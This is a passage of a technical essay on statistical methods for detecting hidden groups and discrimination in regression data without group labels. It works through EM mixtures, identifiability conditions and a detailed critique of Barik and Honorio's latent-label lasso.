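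1. Compute each person's probability pᵢ of belonging to the favoured group, using the odds formula.
2. Refit the lines by choosing b, a₊ and a₋ to minimise Σ [pᵢ(yᵢ − a₊ − bxᵢ)² + (1 − pᵢ)(yᵢ − a₋ − bxᵢ)²]. The average squared residual, with the same weights, becomes the new noise variance, and the average pᵢ becomes the new size of the favoured group.

The second step is ordinary weighted regression in which each person appears twice, once in each group.

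In an example with six employees, each employee's pay is 1 above or below one of two lines, 53 + 2x or 47 + 2x. A single line fitted to all six is 48.67 + 2.13x. The algorithm starts with one line 3 above this fitted line and another 3 below it, a noise level of 3, and groups of equal size.

| Experience | Pay | True group | Residual from the single line | Odds of z = +1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
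| 5 | 56 | −1 | −3.33 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 5 | 58 | −1 | −1.33 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 5 | 64 | +1 | 4.67 | 22.4 | 96% |
| 15 | 76 | −1 | −4.67 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 15 | 82 | +1 | 1.33 | 2.43 | 71% |
| 15 | 84 | +1 | 3.33 | 9.23 | 90% |

Refitting with these probabilities gives a slope of 2.08, a gap of 5.1 and a noise level of 2.3. The slope falls because the refit removes some of the single line's omitted-variable bias. After two more rounds, the slope is 1.92 and the gap is 6.9. The algorithm converges to a slope of 1.9, a gap of 7 and a noise level of 0.8. It assigns all six labels correctly and with near certainty.

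This example is easy because the gap is six times the size of the errors. In general, each round of EM increases the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm climbs to a peak, which may not be the highest. The starting values affect which peak it reaches. If the two lines start in the same place, everyone's probability of belonging to each group stays at the prior, and the lines never separate.

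### What makes the two groups identifiable

Kitamura and Laage (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures*, show that an auditor cannot identify the groups from the data by assuming only that the noise in each group averages zero. For example, the auditor could call the better-paid half of employees at each level of experience one group and the rest the other. The deviations from each half's average pay also average zero, so this division satisfies the assumption as well as the true one does.

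Normal noise rules out such divisions. Two different mixtures of bell curves never have the same distribution, so at any one level of experience the data determine the centres, widths and sizes of the two curves. The auditor still has to match the curves at one level of experience with those at another. In 2000 Christian Hennig published counterexamples to statisticians' long-held belief that this matching was automatic.

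*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) works through a case with a single yes-or-no feature and two groups of equal size and equal noise. The group averages are 2 and 1 among people without the feature, and 4 and −1 among people with it. Either the feature raises the first group's average from 2 to 4 and lowers the second's from 1 to −1, or it lowers the first group's from 2 to −1 and raises the second's from 1 to 4. Both descriptions fit equally well, however much data there is. If the feature had a third level, only one of the descriptions would give two straight lines.

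Hennig's coverage condition generalises this. It requires the number of groups to be smaller than the minimum number of hyperplanes (the equivalents of lines and planes in higher dimensions) needed to cover every combination of feature values in the data. With one feature, a hyperplane is a single point, so two groups require at least three different values. *Bayesian Cluster Weighted Gaussian Models* (2024) gives the version for randomly sampled features, which requires that no hyperplane contain a positive share of the population and is therefore violated by any yes-or-no feature.

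An audit with parallel lines avoids the matching problem, since the wrong match would give the two groups different slopes. But it also cannot use a result by Kitamura and Laage, who prove that the auditor does not need normal noise if the groups' lines are not parallel and the noise in each group has the same distribution at nearby values of some continuous feature. In the simplest case, the top of the pay distribution then follows one line as experience increases, and the bottom follows the other. With parallel lines, the top and bottom move together, as they would with one group.

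If the gap grew by 0.6 for each year of experience, it would be 3 after five years and 12 after twenty, and the standard deviation of the residuals would rise from 6.2 to 8.5. An auditor could treat this rise as evidence of two groups only after ruling out the simpler explanation that pay varies more among senior employees, whatever their group.

As with latent classes, the names of the groups are arbitrary, a problem known as label switching. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) explains that an analyst can estimate properties of the mixture, such as the size of the component with the largest variance, but not the parameters of "component 1".

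### Using skewness to correct an inferred label

If each person has a rough label, weaker assumptions about the noise are enough. *Nonparametric Identification of Regression Models Containing a Misclassified Dichotomous Regressor without Instruments* (Chen, Hu and Lewbel, 2007) considers a regression in which the recorded two-valued label is wrong at an unknown rate. It shows that the data still identify the true group averages if the noise in each true group has zero skewness. The noise need not be normal, and its variance can differ between groups and change with the features.

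In the salary example, employees with ten years of experience average 73 in the favoured group and 67 in the other. If 80 per cent of the inferred labels of each kind are right, attenuation moves these averages to 71.8 and 68.2. The labelling errors also skew the pay distributions, downwards for employees labelled "favoured", a fifth of whom belong to the lower-paid group, and upwards for those labelled "other", a fifth of whom belong to the higher-paid group.

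An auditor can undo the mixing by subtracting a fraction of one inferred group's distribution from the other's and rescaling the result. Chen, Hu and Lewbel consider every such combination, describe each by its average m, and look for those with no skewness. This gives a cubic equation in m, whose roots in the example are 67, 70 and 73. The middle root corresponds to an equal mixture of the two groups, which is also symmetric. The outer two are the groups' true averages, so the auditor recovers the gap of 6 without knowing the error rate.

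The method also requires that the labelling errors be unrelated to pay within each true group, that the labels be better than chance, and that the observed distributions be skewed towards each other. An auditor can check only the last condition in the data. BIFSG labels would probably violate the first condition, since their errors were related to car insurance premiums in North Carolina.

The gap is also hard to estimate precisely because the skewness of pay under each label is only 0.077 in absolute value. The auditor would need about 4,100 people with each label just to detect this skewness. Skewness of 0.05 in the noise does limited harm, giving an estimated gap of 5.9, but at 0.1 the cubic has only one real root and the method gives no estimate.

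*Nonparametric identification and estimation of nonclassical errors-in-variables models without additional information* (Chen, Hu and Lewbel, 2009) extends the approach to hidden variables with more than two values. Without a label, symmetric noise is not enough to recover two groups of equal size, because their mixture is also symmetric and a single group with symmetric noise fits it perfectly.

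### Noise that looks like a group, and noise that hides one

Kitamura and Laage warn that fitting a mixture by maximum likelihood, which is what EM attempts, gives wrong answers even with unlimited data if the assumed shape of the noise is wrong. Ordinary regression is much less sensitive to this assumption, because its slopes are right on average whatever the shape of the noise.

Noise with a bounded component can look like two groups. Suppose the firm has no groups, but everyone gets a bonus that is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 11.8, and the rest of the noise is normal. If the residual variance is 45, the excess kurtosis is −0.08, the same as with two groups and a gap of 6.

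Skewed noise can be mistaken for a small group. A person's pay often varies in proportion to its expected level, which gives it a longer tail at the top. If pay followed a log-normal distribution (meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve) with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 6.5, its skewness would be 0.28. A favoured group of a fifth of employees, with a gap of 6, would produce a skewness of only 0.077. Analysing the logarithm of pay removes the problem if pay is exactly log-normal, but any remaining skewness can still look like a group.

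Unequal noise can hide a real group. Suppose the noise level is 6.6 for half of the employees in each group and 5.4 for the other half, perhaps because some jobs have more variable bonuses. The unequal noise makes the tails heavier by almost exactly as much as the gap of 6 makes them thinner, so the excess kurtosis is close to zero.

Without group labels, all these features of the noise matter as much as the gap itself, and they still matter however large the sample is. An auditor with labels could largely ignore them.

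### Testing for a second group

Statisticians usually test whether a more complicated model is justified by doubling its gain in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, over the simpler model and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution. That distribution does not apply here because, if there is only one group, the mixture describes it equally well with a gap of zero and groups of any size, or with any gap and an empty second group.

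Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that this kind of ambiguity can make confidence intervals uninformative. Suppose the hidden label might be unrelated to everything recorded. Any procedure that always gives an interval for the group's size, and whose interval contains the true size at least 95 per cent of the time in all such cases, must return the entire range from 0 to 100 per cent at least 90 per cent of the time.

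Allowing each group its own noise level can also make the likelihood grow without limit. This happens when one group's line passes exactly through a single employee's pay and that group's noise level shrinks towards zero, leaving a group of one person. Auditors can prevent this by assuming a common noise level or by setting a minimum.

The parametric bootstrap is a common solution to the problem with the chi-squared table. The auditor fits the one-group model, simulates many datasets from it, and fits both the one-group and two-group models to each. The auditor rejects the one-group model if adding a second group improves the fit more on the real data than on nearly all the simulated datasets. But if the simulations use normal noise, a rejection only shows that the real residuals are not normally distributed, which would also be true if pay were skewed within a single group.

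Where features enter the model can change the number of groups it finds. *Mixtures of Experts Models* describes a survey of 1,083 voters before the 1997 Irish presidential election. The analysts chose the number of voting blocs by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. They found four blocs when age and satisfaction with the government affected only which bloc a voter belonged to. When these features could instead affect only voters' preferences within a bloc, the best model had one bloc.

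EM can also report a false gap if it stops too early. *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (2025) shows that when the algorithm fits two regressions to data from one, starting with groups of equal size, the false difference shrinks quickly at first and then very slowly. The same happens with two parallel lines. If there is no real gap and the algorithm knows the noise level, each round reduces a small estimate of γ by a fraction of about (γ/σ)². At γ = 0.1σ, that is 1 per cent a round, so software that stops when progress is slow may report a gap of 0.2σ.

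### Alternating between labels and lines

Yi, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2013), in *Alternating Minimization for Mixed Linear Regression*, prove that finding the two equations, even when they exist, is NP-hard for arbitrary features, so no fast algorithm is likely to solve every case. They therefore assume that the features are independent and follow bell curves centred at zero.

Their algorithm is a simpler relative of EM. It assigns each person to the closer line, refits each line to its own members, and repeats. To find a starting point, it multiplies each person's squared outcome by the matrix of products of their features and averages the results. The two leading eigenvectors of this average show roughly where the two sets of coefficients lie, and a grid search picks the best pair. In tests with 300 records, 10 features and no noise, the algorithm found the exact coefficients from this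 starting point in about seven rounds, while random starting values usually left it far from them. *Alternating Minimization Converges Super-Linearly for Mixed Linear Regression* (2020) shows that convergence accelerates near the true coefficients, but its guarantee again requires starting close to them.

The proof by Yi and colleagues covers only data without noise, and this matters a great deal in an audit. In the salary example, assigning everyone to the closer of two parallel lines is the same as splitting the residuals at zero. The average residuals of the two halves differ by 10.7, although the true gap between the groups is 6. The halves would also differ by 10.7 if the firm had only one group and a noise level of 6.7. EM avoids this error because it weights people by their probabilities of belonging to each group.

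### A convex method that needs no starting point

Chen, Yi and Caramanis (2013), in *A Convex Formulation for Mixed Regression with Two Components*, avoid the choice of a starting point. Without noise, every outcome lies exactly on one of the two lines, so the product of its distances from them is zero. If the groups have coefficients β₁ and β₂, this means

(y − xᵀβ₁)(y − xᵀβ₂) = 0

For employees with ten years of experience and no noise, the equation is (y − 73)(y − 67) = 0, or y² − 140y + 4,891 = 0. The auditor can treat the average of the two lines (70) and their product (4,891) as separate unknowns. The equation is linear in these two unknowns, so the problem has no false peaks. Subtracting the product from the squared average gives 9, and the square root of 9 is γ = 3.

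With several features, the product becomes a matrix, and the method searches for a simple matrix that nearly satisfies the equation for everybody. With noise, the expression averages σ² instead of zero, so the method requires the value of σ². For two parallel lines, this is the same difficulty as before, since γ² and σ² both add to the variance of the residuals.

Chen, Yi and Caramanis prove that no method can achieve a substantially better error rate under their assumptions. They also note that noise generally makes the correct labels impossible to recover, even with accurate coefficients. Yes-or-no features can also prevent recovery. If two features are each +1 or −1 at random, the data look the same whether the first feature or the second has opposite effects in the groups.

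### Guarantees for EM

Kwon, Ho and Caramanis (2020), in *On the Minimax Optimality of the EM Algorithm*, study two groups of equal size with opposite coefficients, so that y = ±xᵀθ + e, where the noise e is normal with known variance. Subtracting the average of the two groups' equations puts groups with different equations into this form, with θ equal to half the difference between their coefficients.

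With n records and d features, the accuracy depends on whether the length of θ is above or below roughly σ(d/n)^¼. If the length is at least σ, the error is about σ√(d/n), as in ordinary regression. The error grows as θ gets smaller. Once θ is below the boundary, the error is about σ(d/n)^¼, and halving it takes 16 times as many records instead of 4. EM also takes many more rounds, about √(n/d). With 5 features and 32,768 records, the two errors are 0.012σ and 0.11σ, ignoring constants.

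To guarantee success from a random start, Kwon and colleagues first run a simplified version of EM that does not adjust for correlations between features. They consider this first step unnecessary in practice.

Luo and Hashemi (2025), in *Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm*, drop the assumption that the groups are equal in size and use EM to estimate the sizes as well. Their guarantee for finite samples holds from any starting point, but only for data without noise.

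| | Noise | Group sizes | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating assignment (Yi and colleagues) | None | Neither very small | Eigenvectors and grid search | Exact coefficients from about d log² d records |
| Convex method (Chen, Yi and Caramanis) | Known level | Nearly equal | None needed | Best possible error rate, up to logarithmic factors |
| EM (Kwon and colleagues) | Normal, known level | Equal | Random direction | Best possible error rate, up to logarithmic factors |
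| EM (Luo and Hashemi) | None | Unequal and unknown | Any | Convergence in finite samples |

All four results assume features that follow bell curves centred at zero. This excludes an intercept, because an intercept is a feature with the same value for everyone. The theorems therefore cover groups that differ in how their features are rewarded, not the constant gap of the salary example. A difference in rewards is easier to detect because it makes the spread of outcomes vary with the features. When the groups' lines are parallel and the noise level is unknown, the groups can be detected only from the shape of the residuals' distribution.

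*Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression* (Kuang and Ooi, 2025) proposes a version of EM that performs better than the standard one with noisy data, many features or many groups. It also introduces a "resolvability" index, which closely tracked the quality of the fitted model in the paper's tests without using the true labels. Since the index is computed from the fitted model's own parameters, it could look just as good when skewed noise has produced the groups.

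An audit of several racial groups would need more than two equations, and the theory for that case is weaker. *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* (2026) notes that EM has a global guarantee for two regressions, but that the guarantee for any number of regressions is local and requires them to be far enough apart relative to the noise. An auditor would need starting values close to the true equations and has no sure way to find them without group labels.

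## Solving sparse regression and clustering together

An auditor whose dataset has many features must work out which of them affect the outcome and who belongs to which group. Barik and Honorio devised the model y = xᵀw + γz + e for a procedure that does both at once. Their theorem guarantees exact recovery, meaning that the procedure finds the correct label for every person in the sample and the correct list of relevant features. Chen, Yi and Caramanis had warned that noise generally makes the correct labels impossible to recover, so the theorem's value depends on how much noise it allows.

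### A lasso with an unknown label for each person

The procedure adds one unknown label per person to the lasso:

minimise (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀw − γzᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁, where every zᵢ is +1 or −1

Here n is the number of people, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auditor has to supply γ, which is half the gap that most audits aim to measure.

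If w were known, the labels would be easy to find. Write rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀw for a person's residual. The term (rᵢ − γzᵢ)² is smallest when zᵢ has the same sign as rᵢ, and it then equals (|rᵢ| − γ)². The labels therefore drop out, and the problem becomes

minimise (1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| − γ)² + λ‖w‖₁

over w alone. Apart from the penalty, the best coefficients are those whose residuals lie closest to +γ or −γ.

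### Why the exact problem is hard

A thousand people can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets of labels. Only sets that match the signs of the residuals for some w can be optimal, which leaves far fewer to check when there are few features. With a single feature and no intercept, each person's residual changes sign at one value of w, so there are at most 1,001 sets to check. With 100 features, the number can exceed 10¹³⁹.

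Barik and Honorio prove that the problem is NP-hard, as Yi and colleagues did for mixtures of regressions. Barik and Honorio eliminate w by solving for it, which leaves a quadratic function of the labels. They treat the matrix in that function as if it could be any matrix, although it is always a projection.

The conclusion still holds, but the proof is different. Suppose there is no penalty, every outcome is zero, and the file has one fewer feature than people. A regression can then fit every pattern except one, and the remaining error is proportional to (a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ)², where the features determine the numbers a₁ to aₙ. Reducing this error to zero means dividing the numbers into two sets with equal sums, which is the NP-hard partition problem.

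### The matrix relaxation

To avoid searching over labels, Barik and Honorio put them in a matrix with n + 1 rows and columns:

Z = [1, zᵀ; z, zzᵀ]

The semicolon separates the top row of blocks from the bottom row. A second matrix holds everything that depends on w:

M(w) = [‖Xw − y‖²/n, (γ/n)(Xw − y)ᵀ; (γ/n)(Xw − y), (γ²/n)I]

X has one row of features per person, y lists the outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives the average squared error of the original problem. The relaxation still requires Z to have 1s on its diagonal and to be positive semidefinite (to have no negative eigenvalues), but it no longer requires Z to be built from a single list of +1s and −1s.

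Each label can now be any number from −1 to +1, and a person with residual r and label z contributes r² − 2γzr + γ² to the sum. For a given w, this is linear in z, so its minimum is again at the sign of r. An auditor can therefore check whether each residual is positive or negative instead of doing the matrix calculation, which involves nearly four million entries for a file of 1,994 records.

It also follows that the relaxed problem has the same minimum as the original one. But it is no easier to solve in the worst case, because any fast method for finding the minimum would also solve the partition problem.

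### The alternating algorithm

Barik and Honorio solve the relaxed problem by alternating between the coefficients and the labels:

1. Set every label to zero.
2. Subtract γ times the current label from each outcome and fit a lasso.
3. Update the labels, which for any non-zero residual means taking its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The first lasso fit ignores the groups. In the EM example, the pay of each of the six employees lies 1 above or below one of two lines that are 6 apart. With γ = 3 and no penalty, the first fit has a slope of 2.13, and the signs of its residuals match all six true groups. The algorithm then subtracts 3 from the pay of those labelled +1, adds 3 to the pay of the others, and refits. The new slope is 1.93, compared with the true value of 2. The signs stay the same, so the algorithm stops.

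This algorithm gives a definite label even to employees with residuals close to zero, whereas EM would give each of them a probability near one half.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem concerns a file with d features, of which only s have non-zero coefficients. All features average zero, and neither they nor the noise have heavier tails than a bell curve. Besides the value of γ, the theorem requires the following:

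- No relevant feature is a linear combination of the other relevant ones.
- Irrelevant features are not too closely related to relevant ones. If an auditor regresses any irrelevant feature on all the relevant ones, the absolute coefficients must add up to at most 1 − α, for some positive α. An irrelevant feature with coefficients of 0.6 on both experience and qualifications would violate this condition, called mutual incoherence.
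- The noise level falls as the sample grows, following σ = k/√(log n) for some constant k.
- The penalty λ is at least (128ρk/α)·√(log d)/n, where ρ describes the spread of the features.

If the number of people is at least of order s³ log d, then with probability approaching 1 as n grows, the solution has the correct label for everyone and a coefficient of zero for every irrelevant feature. The error in the coefficients is at most of order λ√s, and relevant coefficients that are large enough have the correct sign.

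Under this formula, increasing the total number of features from 100 to 500 by adding irrelevant ones raises the required sample size by 35 per cent, while doubling the number of relevant features multiplies it by eight. The formula leaves out a constant, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate an actual sample size.

The proof uses the primal-dual witness technique. Barik and Honorio build the solution they hope to find from the true labels and a lasso fitted only to the relevant features. They then check that it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints.

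Mutual incoherence ensures that the irrelevant coefficients can stay at zero. The condition for the labels reduces to something very simple: every person's residual must have the same sign as their true label. To guarantee this, the proof bounds the probability that anybody's noise, plus the error in their prediction, exceeds γ/2. Roughly, this probability is at most

n · exp(−γ²/8σ²)

These steps show only that the true labels satisfy the KKT conditions. Proving that they are the best solution requires one more property.

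### Whether every stationary point is optimal

A point that satisfies the KKT conditions is called stationary, because small allowed changes do not improve the objective to first order. In a convex problem, where the objective is shaped like a bowl, every stationary point is a global minimum. The relaxed problem is not convex, but Barik and Honorio argue that it is invex. A function φ is invex if some vector function η satisfies

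φ(t₁) − φ(t₂) ≥ η(t₁, t₂)ᵀ∇φ(t₂)

for every pair of points. Where the gradient ∇φ(t₂) is zero, this means that no other point has a lower value. Barik, Sra and Honorio (2023), in *Invex Programs*, give the example x² + 3 sin² x, which is not convex but is stationary only at its minimum.

A direct calculation with one record shows that the relaxed problem does not have this property. Let x = 1 and y = 0, and leave out the penalty. The objective is

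w² + 2γzw + γ²

with the label z anywhere from −1 to +1. At w = 0 and z = 0, its slope is 2w + 2γz = 0 with respect to w and 2γw = 0 with respect to z. All the KKT conditions hold, and the cost is γ². But w = γ with z = −1 costs zero, as does w = −γ with z = +1. A penalty does not remove the problem unless λ is at least 2γ.

The error in the proof is that it omits a check on the constraints. Barik and Honorio cite a theorem by Morgan Hanson under which KKT conditions guarantee a minimum if the objective and the constraints are invex for the same η, but their Lemma 1 covers only the squared error and the penalty. In the one-record example with γ = 1, the lemma's η for going from the stationary point to the solution w = 1, z = −1 would change the two diagonal entries of Z by −1 and −½, while the constraints fix both entries at 1.

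The alternating algorithm can stop at this bad point. It starts with a label of zero, so the first regression gives w = 0. Every label then gives the same objective value, and the algorithm stops if the software returns zero again. The paper's proof that the algorithm reaches the best solution whenever it converges also relies on invexity.

The true labels can still be the best solution in cases covered by the theorem. If the features are unrelated to the group and there is almost no noise, the true coefficients leave everyone's residual very close to +γ or −γ. In a large sample, any other coefficients leave many residuals further from these values. The proof doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find this solution. The calculation also doesn't affect the accuracy of the simulations, in which the algorithm did find it.

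The version in the NeurIPS proceedings has the same lemma, and its supplementary material repeats the proof. Two years later, Barik and colleagues still listed the problem as invex. They propose gradient methods for invex problems and report that these outperformed standard gradient descent from the same starting point, including on constrained problems of this kind. Their convergence rates for constrained problems require that projecting two points onto the constraints never moves them further apart. A gradient method that starts at the bad point in the one-record example stays there.

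### How little noise exact recovery requires

With normal noise, even an auditor who knows the true coefficients mislabels each person with probability Φ(−γ/σ). A larger sample is more likely to include someone with unusually large noise, so labelling everyone correctly requires γ/σ to be at least about √(2 ln n).

| Number of employees | Required γ/σ | Largest noise level for a gap of 6 | Expected wrong labels at σ = 6 |
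|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.99 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.81 | 309 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 0.57 | 309,000 |

With 1,000 employees, the chance of labelling everyone correctly is about 90 per cent at a ratio of 3.7 and 26 per cent at a ratio of 3. The ratio in the salary example is 0.5.

The theorem avoids this limit by assuming that the noise shrinks as the sample grows. For the firm, this would mean that pay is 29 per cent less noisy among a million employees than among a thousand. Hiring more people does not make pay more predictable, so real data are unlikely to satisfy this assumption.

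Even when normal noise shrinks, γ must be more than about 1.4k, or the expected number of wrong labels grows with the sample. The proof uses a cruder bound, which gives the theorem's stated probability only if γ is at least about 4k. In the theorem, γ appears only in the constant that determines the sample size, so readers could wrongly conclude that a large enough sample can compensate for a small γ.

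The minimum penalty is also too small for very large samples. λ has to exceed roughly 2σ√(2 ln d/n) to exclude irrelevant features, because some of them will correlate with the noise by chance. The theorem's minimum falls faster than this threshold as n grows. For uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1, it becomes too small at about 20,000 records. The theorem permits a larger penalty, so an auditor can easily use one.

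In their simulations, Barik and Honorio used 100, 200 or 500 independent, normally distributed features, of which ten affected the outcome. Each label applied to half the people, γ was 2, and k was 0.15. With 1,000 people, the noise level σ is therefore 0.15/√(ln 1,000) = 0.057, and γ/σ is 35. In the salary example, the same ratio would mean a noise level of 86 in currency units instead of 6,000.

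Under these conditions, the method labelled everyone correctly in all 30 runs once the sample was large enough, and it also found the right features. When Barik and Honorio plotted the success rate against n/log d, the curves for 100, 200 and 500 features coincided, as the theorem predicts. They fixed the number of relevant features at ten, so the simulations do not test the factor s³.

They also checked what happens if the auditor supplies the wrong γ, and report that an estimate within 25 per cent of the true value works well, which means 1.5 to 2.5 for a true value of 2. I would expect this tolerance with so little noise, because the labels depend only on the signs of the residuals. An error of 0.5 in γ changes the fitted coefficients slightly but does not flip the sign of a residual near +2. The result is weak evidence for how well such an estimate works when many residuals are close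 to zero.

### A gap created by splitting the residuals

In noisier data, the method has the same fault as the alternating algorithm of Yi and colleagues, because the signs of the residuals produce two groups whether or not any exist. Suppose the auditor in the salary example knows the true line and supplies the true γ of 3. The next table compares that firm with one that has no groups but the same residual variance of 45.

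| | Two groups with a gap of 6 | One group, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the halves' average residuals | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Mean squared error without labels | 45 | 45 |
| Mean squared error with labels from the signs, γ = 3 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| Value of γ that fits best | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The difference between the halves is twice the average absolute residual, or 1.6 times the standard deviation if the noise is normal, so it measures the spread of pay, not discrimination. Choosing γ by how well the method fits does not help, because the best-fitting value is the average absolute residual, which again implies a gap of 10.7.

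The smaller error in the third row isn't evidence of groups either, since it appears in both columns. In the firm with two groups, the true labels would leave a mean squared error of 36, well above 21.8. The sign-based labels fit better because each one depends on the employee's own noise. Even with no groups, such labels remove 64 per cent of the variance when the noise is normal and γ is chosen to fit best.

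The labels also do not correct the omitted-variable bias. If the auditor has to estimate the slope too, the method's estimate for a year of experience is 2.59 in a large sample with a negligible penalty, compared with 2.60 from a regression without labels and a true value of 2.

### When a feature coincides with the group

Suppose the file has a feature x that always equals z, such as membership of a pension scheme that admits only the favoured group. To keep the example simple, assume that experience plays no role, the scheme has no effect on pay, and there is very little noise. Pay relative to the firm's average is then 3z, and two descriptions fit equally well:

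- The coefficient of x is 0 and the labels are correct, which gives 3z.
- The coefficient of x is 6 and every label is wrong, which gives 6z − 3z = 3z.

Adding 2γ to the coefficient and reversing all the labels never changes the fit. The penalty is smaller for the first description, so here it selects the correct labels. But if membership really lowers pay, with a coefficient of −4, relative pay is −4z + 3z = −z. A coefficient of +2 with reversed labels gives the same result, since 2z − 3z = −z. The penalty is smaller for +2 than for −4, so the solution labels everyone incorrectly.

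Both descriptions satisfy the theorem's numbered assumptions, so its claim of a unique correct solution cannot hold for a feature like this. The model excludes such features indirectly, because Barik and Honorio state that the two groups have expected outcomes of +γ and −γ. The theorem should list this as a condition. An auditor cannot check the condition without group labels, and features that differ between groups are common in real data.

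With the noise level of 6 from the salary example, and again no effect of membership on pay, a coefficient of 3 on x fits better than either description. It accounts for the whole gap between the groups and leaves only noise in the residuals. The labels then follow the noise, so they are right for half the employees. The mean squared error is 16.3, compared with 21.8 for either description when the method takes its labels from the signs.

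### Extensions to different equations and outliers

In *Sparse Mixed Linear Regression with Guarantees*, Barik and Honorio (2022) apply the same approach to groups that each have their own sparse coefficients, so a feature can affect the outcome differently in each group. The auditor no longer supplies γ. The theorem again guarantees the correct label for everyone, this time when each group has on the order of s³ log² d samples.

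The noise condition is more explicit than in the earlier paper. Every person's outcome must be closer to their own group's equation than to the other group's, by at least a fixed margin in squared error. With two parallel lines, nobody's noise can move their outcome past the midpoint between the lines, which is the requirement in the table above. An auditor who has neither the labels nor the equations cannot check whether this condition holds.

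Barik and Honorio call this problem invex too, but it has stationary points that are not global minima. If the two groups have the same penalty, one such point leaves every label undecided and gives both groups the same pooled regression. Changing a label then has no effect because the two equations are identical, and neither equation can improve while the labels are undecided. For example, if two people have the same features but outcomes of +1 and −1, the pooled regression predicts zero for both and is off by 1 each time, although two separate equations could fit them perfectly.

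A third paper, *Outlier-robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model Using Invexity* (Barik and Honorio, 2023), treats some records as outliers. It chooses at least m records and fits a sparse regression to them at the same time. An auditor might use this approach if one pay equation fit most employees but not a small group.

The method requires every outlier to fit the true equation worse than every ordinary record does. Barik and Honorio note that if at least m outliers follow an equation of their own, the method may estimate that equation instead. In this case they recommend a mixture of regressions. They also acknowledge that a proof of invexity "does not readily provide an algorithm", and *Invex Programs* set out to provide one.

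### Crime rates and school grades

The 2021 paper also applies the method to two public datasets, one of crime rates in 1,994 American communities and one of the grades of 649 Portuguese secondary school students. Barik and Honorio rescaled every feature and outcome to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They set γ to half the range of the outcome.

| | Crime | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Features used | 100 | 39 |
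| Records labelled +1 | 816 | 420 |
| Their average outcome | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Records labelled −1 | 1,178 | 229 |
| Their average outcome | −0.55 | −0.42 |
| Reported mean squared error | 0.0265 | 0.0494 |
| Errors of 12 published methods | 0.020 to 0.041 | 3.59 to 5.62 |

The main predictors the method selected for crime were the share of homes without a telephone, two measures of low schooling and rent levels for cheaper housing. For grades, it selected the student's school, past failures and whether the student wanted to enter higher education.

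Barik and Honorio conclude that the method recovered groups with bias in both datasets. However, they had no true labels to check the groups against, and the method would have divided the records into two groups whether or not the data contained bias. They could have compared the groups with recorded attributes. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), the source of the published errors, divides the same communities into 970 with larger Black populations and 1,024 others, and it uses gender as the protected attribute for the students. The comparison would have shown whether the recovered groups were related to a protected group, although a match would not have proved discrimination.

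The choice of γ is hard to justify. Setting it to half the range of outcomes assumes that group membership alone accounts for a difference as large as the full range. An outcome with a standard deviation of 1 must have a range of at least 2, so under the model the two groups' average outcomes should differ by at least 2. In the results they differ by 1.35 for crime and 0.65 for grades.

Too large a γ can also make the regression worse. If crime rates are scaled from 0 to 1 and γ is set to half the range, γ is 0.5. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* reports a mean squared error of 0.033 for a standard linear regression, or a typical residual of 0.18. Most residuals are therefore well below γ, and the method can reduce its objective by choosing coefficients that make them larger.

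The reported errors cannot be right for the stated settings. The rescaled features and outcomes average zero and the model has no intercept, so the average prediction error must equal γ times the average label, up to sign. For crime, the average label is (816 − 1,178)/1,994 = −0.18. Since γ is at least 1, the mean squared error must be at least 0.18², or 0.033, but the reported value is 0.0265. For grades, it must be at least 0.087, but the reported value is 0.0494. Barik and Honorio may have used a different scale, a different γ, an intercept or a second regression, but they describe none of these.

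Whatever the explanation, the errors are not comparable with the published ones. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* trained each method on 70 per cent of the records and measured its errors on the other 30 per cent. Barik and Honorio's method uses each record's own outcome to choose its label, so it could not predict a new community's crime rate in the same way. The label would depend on the rate it was predicting.

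Barik and Honorio note that none of the 12 methods had a lower error for grades than theirs. But they rescaled the outcome, and the published errors evidently also refer to grades on their original scale. On the rescaled outcome, predicting the average grade for every student gives an error of 1, which is also far below 3.59.

In the proceedings version, Barik and Honorio caution that the method does not show whether the bias it finds is good or bad, and they warn against using it as a "silver bullet" to justify fairness. They advise auditors to consult an expert in the field and regress the recovered label on predictors the expert suggests. These predictors should be ones that the original regression left out, because its residuals, and therefore the labels, will usually have little relation to the features it includes. For the communities, an expert might suggest how consistently the local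 police record violent crime, which could change the reported rate without any difference in crime itself.

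## Searching for clusters of people with unusually bad outcomes

Barik and Honorio's method estimates a hidden group label for each person, and it divides people into two groups even if no such groups exist. A less ambitious approach is to search for clusters of people who have similar recorded features and unusually bad outcomes. This doesn't require assuming that the people in a cluster belong to a protected group, and human experts judge whether their treatment is unfair.

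Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya designed such a method for recommendation systems, which often work badly for people with minority tastes (*Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, 2021). Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues adapted it to government decisions and added statistical tests (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025).

### The clustering algorithm

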